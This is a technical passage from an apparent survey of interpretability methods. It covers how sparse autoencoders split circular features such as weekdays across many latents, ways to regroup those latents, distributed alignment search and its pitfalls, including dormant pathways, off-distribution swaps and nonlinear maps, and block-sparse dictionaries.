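Dalili and Mahdavi limit these results to the $\ell_1$ penalty and state that they do not show TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary. TopK does not penalize the size of a code. But it fixes the number of active latents, so using only one for the weekday leaves more for other features, which may create a similar pressure. Neither theorem shows that this pressure affects training.

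### Tiling at the expense of rarer features

The same effect appears in trained autoencoders. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with an $\ell_1$ penalty on points from a circle. As they added latents, each one became active on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly, levelling off after dozens of latents.

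A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so those spent on a common circle are unavailable for rarer features. To work out the cost, Michaud and colleagues adapt a model of how neural networks divide their capacity. They assume that every latent belongs to one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then a sum over features,

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

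where $p_i$ is how often feature $i$ occurs, $n_i$ is the number of latents it gets, and $L_i$ is the loss on that feature. They let the frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that tiling keeps paying off slowly for a long time.

The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

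$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents finds only five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features, even though only the most common feature could be tiled and every other feature needed one latent. Nearly all the remaining latents tiled that one feature's manifold.

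Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the features. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at roughly two latents per dimension. Real features often vary in this way. For instance, the radius of the weekday circle in GPT-2 changes with intensity.

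The $\ell_1$ theorem assumes that every input gets its best possible code, but a trained encoder has to compute the code with one linear map and a threshold. This difference probably explains why the preceding result appears inconsistent with the theorem. On a unit circle, a latent that should be active only within 7.5 degrees of its direction needs a threshold of 0.99. The same latent is active within 60 degrees at radius 2 and never active at radius 0.5, so narrow tiles stop working once the radius varies.

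Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of extreme tiling in Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. If a thousand latents tiled one circle, each would be almost parallel to its neighbours, but few latents in these dictionaries had a near-duplicate. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity (the inner product of two unit vectors) above 0.97. In the one dictionary they examined closely, every such neighbour was dead (never active). They leave open whether real dictionaries lose rare features to tiling. The available evidence points to moderate splitting rather than the extreme tiling in the simulation.

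### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues ask when a standard dictionary could hold a manifold compactly. Capture, as defined earlier, needs one small set of latents for the whole manifold, and they allow that set to be no larger than the manifold's span dimension. They then prove that a dictionary captures a manifold under four conditions:

- The manifold lies in a $k$-dimensional affine subspace.
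- The dictionary contains $k$ latents whose directions span exactly that subspace, once the offset is removed.
- No two directions in the dictionary have an inner product larger in size than $\mu$, where $\mu < 1/(2k-1)$.
- The dictionary reconstructs every point of the manifold with an error of at most $\lambda$.

The capture error is then at most a constant times $\lambda$. (Here $\lambda$ is an error, not the weight of the penalty.)

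The third condition requires all directions in the dictionary to be at least 70.5 degrees apart for a circle and at least 84.8 degrees apart for a six-dimensional curve. A ring of 24 latents spaced 15 degrees apart violates this condition.

The second condition assumes that the dictionary already contains the compact group, so the theorem doesn't predict that training will produce one. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one, orthogonal matching pursuit, which builds a code by repeatedly adding the direction that best fits what remains. This procedure can use negative coefficients, whereas ReLU latents are never negative and so need at least three directions to surround the centre of a circle.

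When capture fails, the manifold is tiled, and Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen.

| Regime | Number of latents | Active at a given point | How the latents relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most the span dimension | The same group everywhere | Active together |
| Shattering | Many more | One or a few, with little overlap between regions | Mutually exclusive |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, in heavily overlapping sets | Together in one region, exclusive across distant ones |

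If the variable is the day of the week, shattering would give each day its own latent. With dilution, several latents would be active on Monday, some of them would also be active on Tuesday, and no small group would account for the whole week.

To see all three regimes, they built synthetic data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each input was a sum of four of these in a 128-dimensional space. They trained TopK dictionaries of 512 latents with between 3 and 25 active at once, then checked how well a few chosen latents could reconstruct each manifold's contribution.

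Capture was best with about four active latents. With fewer, each latent responded to several unrelated manifolds, and each manifold was split across several latents. With more, redundant latents were also active and the codes became diluted. The evidence below four is limited, since only one of the nine numbers of active latents tested was in that range. But the results above four matter more for language models, whose dictionaries usually have dozens of active latents. Allowing more active latents removes the geometric reason for splitting a manifold, but it also allows redundancy.

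Bhalla and colleagues then trained dictionaries on layer 19 of Llama 3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. They compared five designs: standard $\ell_1$, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which applies TopK's limit across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). Most of the dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, with 64 to 256 active per token.

None of these designs produced compact capture. When latents were added one at a time for each manifold, with the most useful chosen at each step, the reconstruction averaged over manifolds and designs kept improving well past the span dimension before levelling off. This places these dictionaries in the dilution regime. The result fills part of the gap left by the $\ell_1$ theorem by showing that TopK and its relatives also split variables, although the experiment does not identify the cause.

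The latents covered overlapping parts of each variable. On the curve of years, some were active every ten years, tracking the last digit, while others responded to a particular decade. On the weekday circle, different latents responded most strongly to different days. Because the year latents together represent both the decade and the last digit, someone who inspects only one could easily mistake it for a feature about years ending in 7.

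### Regrouping by direction

One can also accept the splitting and look for latents that belong together after training. Engels and colleagues group them by where their decoder directions point:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions.
2. Link the pairs above a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. (They also used spectral clustering, which splits the same network of similarities in a different way.)
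3. Run the autoencoder on text and reconstruct each activation from one cluster's latents alone, skipping tokens where none of them is active.
4. Search the principal components of the reconstructions for circles and other shapes, by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

The method relies on latents tiling the variable, so that each latent is similar to its neighbours. If seven latents point at the seven weekdays, evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Monday and Thursday have a cosine similarity of −0.90, but a threshold of 0.5 still joins them through Tuesday and Wednesday.

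This procedure found ordered circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. Engels and colleagues first spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye, then ranked all 1,000 clusters by how irreducible they were. Weekdays came 9th, months 28th and years 15th. A second way of combining the two scores put months at 105th, so the ranking is a useful filter but would not have singled out every circle. They don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. There may be few to find, or finding the others may require looking at more than two dimensions or better clustering.

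They also tested whether the recovered plane affects the model's answers. GPT-2 has the circles but answers only 8 of 49 weekday-arithmetic questions correctly, so they used Mistral 7B, which answers 31 correctly. They took the plane from the layer-8 weekday cluster and fitted a map from it to the angles of the seven days. As in their tests with the circular probe, they wrote a new day into the plane and replaced the rest of the activation with its average.

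The measure is the raw score of the original answer minus that of the answer for the new day, so more negative numbers mean a stronger effect.

| Source of the plane | Applied at layer 8 | Applied at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder cluster from layer 8 | −2.01 | −2.32 |
| Circular probe fitted at layer 8 | −2.58 | 0.029 |

The labelled probe did somewhat better than the cluster's plane at its own layer, but it had no useful effect two layers earlier, where the cluster's plane still worked. This is plausibly because the probe could choose any plane within five principal components and fitted details specific to layer 8, while the cluster's plane had already been fixed without labels. The experiment was not entirely unsupervised, since labels were still needed to match positions in that plane to particular days.

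### Regrouping by co-activation

Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions can miss a group. Two perpendicular latents that capture a plane perfectly have a similarity of 0, so no positive threshold will link them. Tiled latents can also be far apart, with too few others in between to form a chain. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group latents by when they are active instead of by their directions.

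Simple correlation is a poor guide here, because two latents may be active together only because both respond to the same topic. Bhalla and colleagues use a pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed for interacting magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not. In this model, the log-probability of a pattern of activity is

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i s_i\Big(h_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big),$$

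where the factor of one half corrects for counting each pair twice. The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents once all the others are known, and it is zero when no such link remains. A positive coupling means that the two tend to be active together, and a negative one that they tend to exclude each other.

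Captured manifolds should have mostly positive couplings, shattered ones strongly negative couplings, and diluted ones a mixture. The method therefore looks for communities of latents with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether each community's codes lie in a few dimensions. This pattern of signs is less clear with ReLU latents, because a captured circle may use separate latents for the two ends of an axis, and those are never active together.

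On the synthetic data, the couplings separated the manifolds most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, more than the four that were best for capture. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five similarity measures on three latents each for colours, weekdays and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that the other is, separated the three groups best. Similarity of directions and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test covered only nine latents and gives little reason to prefer the Ising model over the simpler measure.

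The Ising method, applied without labels to a whole BatchTopK dictionary, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Dilution remains a problem because latents that respond to several things blur the boundaries between groups. Bhalla and colleagues themselves regard regrouping as a workaround.

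### Spread out, but often still there

Critics of sparse autoencoders point out that retraining produces different latents, steering with one latent is unreliable, and descriptions of single latents are often vague or wrong. Bhalla and colleagues reply that all three problems are expected when a curve is spread over many latents. Latents can tile a circle in many equally good ways, so different training runs can produce different sets. Steering with one latent moves the activation off the curve. One latent's active examples show only a small part of the variable, so a description based on them can be vague or wrong.

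The latents of different autoencoders agreed weakly when matched by decoder direction, but their codes agreed strongly when compared on the points of a particular manifold. This is some direct evidence that the dictionaries had divided the variable differently but preserved much the same geometry.

Prediction tests support the same view. In a BatchTopK dictionary for GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi chose latents that detect a family of words, such as weekdays or countries, and trained a classifier on them to identify which member was present. The classifier was right 68.9% of the time with up to six latents and 86.7% with up to 24, so much of the information missing from the first six was in other latents in the dictionary.

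This defence is stronger for reconstruction than for interpretation. It explains why the criticisms arise but does not show that regrouping would resolve them. The weekday plane in Mistral 7B is the clearest case where a regrouped set of latents could steer the model, and most clusters in the search that found it had no obvious meaning. Anyone who wants to use a split variable still has to find its latents, decide which to include, and test the group as a single unit.

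## Finding the subspace from labelled interventions

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from the variable, so there are no scattered latents to regroup afterwards. It needs labels for every training prompt that give the variable's value and the answer the model should produce if that value changed. It then uses gradient descent to search for a single subspace, of a dimension fixed in advance, where swapping activations changes the answer in that way.

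Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS to replace brute-force searches through groups of neurons. They tried it on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, equal or unequal. The learned subspaces for the two equality relations reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 100%, compared with at most 73% for sets of individual neurons.

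### The weekday task, step by step

Suppose the task is to answer questions such as "what is two days after Monday?"

1. Write down the causal model. Its inputs are a starting day $S$ and an offset $n$, and its output is $S + n$, counted around the week. The variable to find is $S$.
2. Run the language model on every combination of day and offset, and keep the questions it answers correctly.
3. Draw pairs of base and source prompts, and compute the counterfactual answer from the causal model. With "two days after Monday" as the base and "four days after Friday" as the source, swapping the starting day should give Sunday, which is two days after Friday.
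4. Choose a layer and a token position.
5. Freeze the language model and learn $k$ orthonormal directions (perpendicular, each of length one) whose swapping makes the counterfactual answers as likely as possible.
6. Measure IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

The pairs in step 3 determine what the subspace may contain. Because the two offsets in a pair differ, the loss rises if the subspace carries the offset as well as the starting day. Training does not exclude variables that never differ within a pair. For example, if every prompt is in English, the subspace can also carry the language of the text without raising the loss.

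Step 4 usually means trying several places, because the variable moves through the model. The starting day is present at its own token in the early layers and reaches the last token later, where the model combines it with the offset. After that, the activation may no longer hold the starting day separately. Tokens before "Monday" are a useful control because the model processes text from left to right, so their activations cannot contain the starting day. A high IIA there would point to a mistake in the experiment.

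### The loss and two forms of the rotation

Let the columns of $V$ be the $k$ directions, and let $h'_n(V)$ be the activation after swapping their span in pair $n$. DAS minimises the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(V) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p\big(y_n^{*} \,\big|\, x_n,\ h'_n(V)\big), \qquad V^\top V = I_k,$$

where $x_n$ is the base prompt and $y_n^{*}$ is the counterfactual answer. For an answer of several tokens, the loss adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, with the correct earlier tokens already in place. The gradient passes through the later layers of the language model, but only $V$ changes.

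The original version of DAS learns a full $d \times d$ rotation $R$. The first few coordinates of $Rh$ belong to one variable, the next few to another, and the rest keep their base values. This is convenient for learning several variables at once because their subspaces are automatically perpendicular. With a single variable, most of the matrix is unnecessary, because the swap depends only on the span of $k$ of its rows. A smaller version learns only those $k$ directions, which takes 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a 4,096-dimensional activation and $k = 8$.

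DAS can find different subspaces from different random starts. Geiger and colleagues report the best of three runs, so their figures don't show how well a typical run does. Anyone using DAS to locate a weekday subspace should report every run and check whether they all converged on the same subspace.

### Learning the dimension with a mask

DAS needs a separate run for every value of $k$. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoid this with Boundless DAS, which learns the dimension along with the rotation. It keeps the full matrix $R$ and gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For a single variable that takes up the leading coordinates, the weight on coordinate $i$ is essentially

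$$m_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where the boundary $b$ is a learned number and the temperature $\beta$ controls how sharp the boundary is. (With several variables, a second factor gives each one its own stretch of coordinates.) The swap then becomes a blend,

$$h' = R^\top\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

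With $b = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, coordinates 6, 8 and 10 have weights of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Because the boundary is soft, gradient descent can adjust its position. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the boundary. At $\beta = 0.1$, coordinate 7 has a weight of almost 1 and coordinate 9 almost 0. For testing, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, and the number of ones is the subspace's dimension.

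The objective stated by Wu and colleagues contains only the cross-entropy, so it does not penalize including coordinates that do not affect the answer. The learned dimension can therefore be larger than necessary to represent the variable, and it is still worth running ordinary DAS at a few smaller values of $k$.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, which had to say whether a price fell between two bounds. They wrote four causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers alone could not distinguish them. Two compare the price with one or both bounds, and their IIA matched or exceeded Alpaca's task accuracy of 85%. The other two, one based on the midpoint of the interval and one on the interval as a whole, peaked at about 72%, compared with roughly 60% for a random rotation.

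This shows the value of fitting rival causal models. It is weaker evidence of how well the mask measures dimension, because the variables in the two successful models were yes-or-no comparisons rather than circles.

### Choosing the dimension

The usual approach is to train at several values of $k$, plot IIA on held-out pairs, and choose the smallest $k$ at which the curve levels off. A larger subspace than necessary tends to also contain other variables. In the equality network, which had 16 neurons per layer, IIA was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight.

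We can then compare the dimension at which the curve plateaus with the dimension spanned by the average activations for each value. If the seven days lie on a circle in a single plane, two directions are enough to give the right answer for every pair of days, but one is not. If each day has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, the seven points span six dimensions around their average, and the curve should keep rising past two dimensions.

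The two numbers can differ, though, because a swap only has to bring the activation closer to the right day than to any other. Suppose the days have seven perpendicular codes of length one, and we swap every dimension that distinguishes them except the direction separating Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday from the other four days. This leaves five dimensions. Replacing Monday with Friday then gives a point whose coordinate is 0.75 along Friday's direction and 0.33 along Monday's, so the point is still closest to Friday. The same five dimensions work for all 42 ordered pairs. Three dimensions can't work for every pair, because the original day and its replacement would be tied on average across the swaps.

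For weekdays, a plateau at two therefore suggests a plane, and a plateau at four or five suggests something closer to separate codes.

### A 22-dimensional subspace for numbers

Numbers have many more values than weekdays, and the choice of $k$ is less clear. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B-it, which accepts text and images. The model solved additions and subtractions with results from 0 to 99, typed or shown as a picture. They used the $k$-column form of DAS at layer 43 of 48, on the last token before the answer, and counted a swap as successful only if the model wrote the entire intended number.

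They compared $k = 16$, 22 and 32, and chose the smallest value that kept at least 90% of the $k = 32$ score in all four conditions. Because $k = 16$ fell below 90% in two conditions, they used 22. This rule doesn't show where the score levels off, because it accepts a loss of up to 10% and they compared no values above 32. Swaps using the final 22-dimensional subspaces succeeded 69% to 86% of the time, depending on the condition.

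Kantamneni and Tegmark's number helix spans at most eight dimensions, while 100 unrelated codes could span 99. To see how much of the subspace was periodic, Juan and colleagues ranked its directions by how closely they matched sine and cosine features of the number. In Gemma, the 11 best-matching directions recovered 23% of the full effect and the other 11 recovered about 7%, so most of the effect depends on using both sets together. In Llama 3.1-8B, 11 of 16 directions recovered 84%. The periodic description therefore accounts for most of the effect in Llama but much less of it in Gemma.

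The 22 dimensions have two parts with different functions. Gemma writes a number one digit at a time, and its output layer has a vector for each of the ten digits. With their average subtracted, these vectors span nine dimensions. Juan and colleagues split the subspace into nine "readout" directions, which contain all of its overlap with that span, and 13 "latent" directions perpendicular to the span.

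They then combined readout and latent parts from different runs. For example, they took the readout part from a run whose answer was 52 and the latent part from a run whose answer was 57. The model wrote the second number (here 57) in 69% of such cases, but in only 9% when the latent part came from an unrelated number. The readout part mostly controls the digit about to be written, while the latent part holds information that the model uses for the next one. A single DAS subspace had captured both parts because the loss covered the whole answer.

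A subspace learned in one setting may not carry over to another. Juan and colleagues scored transfer on a scale where 0% is the result for a random subspace and 100% is the result for a subspace trained in the new setting. Transfer between text and images with the same operation scored 53%. They then fitted a rotation and a single scale factor to match the changes that swaps cause in the two subspaces, which raised the score on held-out expressions to 91%, compared with 72% for rotation alone. The relative positions of the numbers were therefore similar in both formats, even though the directions differed. A poor transfer score does not by itself mean that the model uses a different code.

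### The subspace and the shape inside it

DAS finds a subspace that contains the variable, but no term in its loss favours a circle, an ordering of the days or equal gaps between them. The loss depends only on the answers after swaps, and a swap within the subspace replaces the base's code exactly with the source's. If $k$ is large enough, seven perpendicular codes can give the right answers. Even with $k = 2$, the days could be in a scrambled order around the circle and every swap would still succeed. The order and spacing have to be checked on the codes themselves, for instance with the shortest-closed-route test.

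A subspace can also contain the information needed to compute a variable without containing the variable itself. Geiger and colleagues found an example in BERT, an earlier language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. A 256-dimensional subspace at layer 9 behaved as if it held the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%.

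They then kept that subspace fixed and trained a second rotation inside it to find the identity of one of the words. This rotation reached 98% accuracy, so the subspace encoded the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them. In the equality network, the same test reached only 51%, about chance, so the subspace there encoded the relation itself.

The corresponding risk in the weekday task is that a subspace at the last token might pass every test for "the answer is Wednesday" while storing "Monday" and "two" separately. Training a second rotation to find the starting day inside that subspace would reveal this.

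### Subspaces that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a subspace can pass the swap test without being the one the model uses. Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds $x$ but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning it is always zero.

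Swapping along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ leaves the third unit unchanged. With a base of $x = 1$ and a source of $x = 5$, the hidden activation changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. The swap moves information about the source from the first unit into the second, which then changes the output through a path that the network never normally uses.

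Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient's name. The variable was whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two introduced. They trained one DAS direction in the hidden layer of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that expands the activation, applies a nonlinearity and shrinks the result. The last step reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on later computation. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, the running activation to which every layer adds its output.

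The first measure below is the fall in the model's preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original preference. A value above 100% means the preference has reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
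| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and swapping the entire hidden layer does not help. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so the last row gives the result after removing the part that the three most relevant attention heads do not read. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which makes it hard to argue that the trained MLP was using that direction. Subspaces of 100 dimensions had the same problem.

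Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, object to the test that removes the disconnected part in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may lie partly along them. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the signal. After the disconnected part is removed, a swap from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so the test would wrongly reject this unit.

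That calculation depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, the swap gives 5 again, but the same test on the misleading direction also gives 5. With a single output, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length, so rescaling makes the test useless here. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. Either way, the reply is right that the test fails in this network, but this doesn't show that the test is uninformative in GPT-2, whose MLP has many outputs.

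The experimental objections in the reply are stronger. An IIA of 4.2% would normally mean that DAS had found nothing. The preference measure can also fall by half while the model's answers stay the same, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that moves the preference halfway still matters. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they trained each direction on a single pair of prompts. Wu and colleagues point out that this training only requires the direction to produce the source's answer, so it need not work on any other fact.

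The two groups agree on much of the practice. Both found the name-position variable in the residual stream and almost nothing usable in the MLP. The reply reports an IIA of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, since everything written earlier at that position has to pass through it, and the number subspaces in Gemma were found there. Using many training pairs and separate test pairs guards against the simplest failures, but a dormant direction can also generalise. The MLP direction generalised to sentences with new names and templates, so checks on the mechanism are still useful after a good held-out score.

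### Swaps that leave the usual distribution

A dormant pathway matters because the swap creates an activation that the model would not produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that such activations are common. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $1.41r$ from the centre. They prove that for almost any shape of natural region, some swap of this kind produces a point outside it. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, because it contains every combination of its coordinate values.

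Swapping the whole weekday plane avoids splitting the circle, but the plane can still be mismatched with the rest of the activation. If Friday tends to occur in different contexts from Monday, a swap may put Friday's code into a context where it never appears. Grant and colleagues measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three methods, including Boundless DAS on Alpaca. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

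Such a shift can be harmless if later layers are unaffected by the unusual part, or if the activation stays well within the region that leads to the same answer. Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which the shift is harmful. They move inputs of class B towards class A by adding the difference between the two class averages, a cruder edit than a swap. The network then outputs A for both inputs, but for one of them this depends on a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural example. In an extended version of the network, the same edit produces A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. A test set without the contexts that produce C would not reveal the problem.

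Their remedy adds a term to the DAS loss. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended combination of values, and call the result $h_{\text{CL}}$, the counterfactual latent. If the base is "two days after Monday" and the source supplies Friday, this would be the average activation for questions about two days after Friday. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left[\tfrac12\lVert h' - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac12\cos(h', h_{\text{CL}})\right],$$

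where $\epsilon$ sets the weight of the added term. On Alpaca, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

In a second version, Grant and colleagues apply the term only inside the learned subspaces and drop the original loss. On synthetic data with ten classes, the distance fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%. The subspaces also transferred better to classes absent from training. This version has been tested only on simple synthetic data, and a smaller distance does not rule out an active hidden pathway. The term also penalises harmless and harmful shifts alike. For weekdays, however, it would be easy to compute, since natural prompts exist for every combination of day and offset.

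### Why the map is a rotation

DAS looks for the variable after a rotation, which can only change the axes. One could instead apply any invertible function $\phi$, swap some coordinates of $\phi(h)$ and map back with $\phi^{-1}$. This would find variables that no linear subspace isolates, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it also makes success nearly meaningless. With no limit on $\phi$, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

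- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every input has a different activation at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each step of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this works. If every input has its own activation, no information about the input is lost, so a flexible enough $\phi$ can compute the variable and write it into the chosen coordinates. When a swap creates a new combination of coordinates, $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to an activation that produces the required answer. The experiment then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

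The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, and finding it might in principle require impossible amounts of data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps made from invertible neural networks and tested them on held-out examples. On the name-prediction task from the dormant-pathway experiments, these maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia language models, which cannot do the task. With rotations instead, the 410-million-parameter model came close to full alignment only once it was fully trained, and IIA rose roughly in step with its accuracy on the task.

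In the small equality network, the variables could be found with rotations in the first layer but largely not by the third, while nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer. Any claim about which layer holds a variable therefore depends on the kind of map allowed.

Restricting the map to rotations is especially important for recovering shapes. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so a circle inside the subspace is also a circle in the model's activations. A nonlinear map could bend a line into a circle, in which case the shape would reflect the map more than the activations. A rotation can still isolate the curved variables considered so far, such as a weekday circle or a number helix, because each lies within a linear subspace.

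A linear subspace may not capture every variable. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences can store variables in ways that no linear subspace separates. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in pretrained large language models. This is only modest evidence that none exist, since most searches have used linear methods and would have missed one.

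A rotation does not rule out dormant pathways, which need only a single direction, and it can still overfit when the activation is large. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on randomly initialised networks with a 16-dimensional input. IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A weekday experiment with seven days and seven offsets carries a similar risk, because it has only 49 distinct questions per template while the activation has thousands of dimensions. Repeating the whole procedure on a randomly initialised copy of the model, with the same $k$ and the same pairs, shows how much of the score comes from overfitting.

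## Training a dictionary whose units are subspaces

Distributed alignment search only finds variables that someone has already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but it tends to split a variable such as the weekday across single directions. Block-sparse dictionaries are also trained without labels, but each unit is a block of decoder directions that switches on and off as a whole, and several numbers give the position inside the block.

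The idea is older than language models. Yuan and Lin (2006) proposed the group lasso, a regression penalty that keeps or drops whole groups of variables together. Eldar and Bölcskei, in *Block-Sparsity* (2008), studied when the active blocks of a signal can be recovered using a known dictionary. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) used independent subspace analysis to learn subspaces from natural images. They kept only the total activity in each subspace, so a unit could respond to an edge regardless of its exact location. The newer dictionaries also keep the position inside the subspace, which distinguishes Monday from Friday in a weekday block.

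### From the assumed model to a penalty on blocks

*Structuring Sparsity* assumes that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, out of a much larger set, and that each manifold lies in a subspace of low dimension $r$. With noise, this is the sum of subspaces from the first section, $h = \sum_g V_g y_g + \xi$. The dictionary then has to recover which manifolds contribute and where the activation lies on each of them. The choice of manifolds should be sparse because few contribute at once, but the coordinates within each subspace should not be, since most points on a weekday circle have two nonzero coordinates.

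A spike-and-slab prior expresses this difference. With probability $1-\rho$, the coordinates $y_g$ are exactly zero (the spike). With probability $\rho$, they are spread evenly over an $r$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ (the slab). If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the log-probability of a set of codes has three parts:

- The reconstruction error contributes $-\lVert h - \sum_g V_g y_g\rVert_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$.
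- Each inactive block contributes $\log(1-\rho)$.
- Each active block contributes $\log\rho - \log \operatorname{vol}(B_R)$, where $\operatorname{vol}(B_R)$ is the volume of the ball.

Flipping the sign, multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and dropping constants shows that the most probable codes minimise

$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert h - \sum_g V_g y_g\Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\#\{g : y_g \neq 0\}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2\log\!\left(\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\operatorname{vol}(B_R)\right).$$

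The penalty counts active blocks. Because the slab is flat, the position inside an active block costs nothing.

As an example, let $R = 10$ and let 20 of 4,096 blocks be active on average. Switching on a one-dimensional block adds a penalty of $8.3\sigma^2$, and switching on a six-dimensional block adds $20.8\sigma^2$, so the larger block has to reduce the reconstruction error by more to be worth using. But six separate one-dimensional blocks would add $49.9\sigma^2$, so a variable that uses all six dimensions incurs a smaller penalty as one unit.

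The individual values of $\lambda$ are somewhat arbitrary. They depend on the units of the coordinates, because the derivation compares the probability of an exact zero with a probability density. The saving of $29.1\sigma^2$ from using one block instead of six doesn't depend on that choice of units.

Other slabs give related penalties. A Gaussian slab adds a term proportional to the squared length of each active code, and a slab that decays exponentially with length gives the group lasso.

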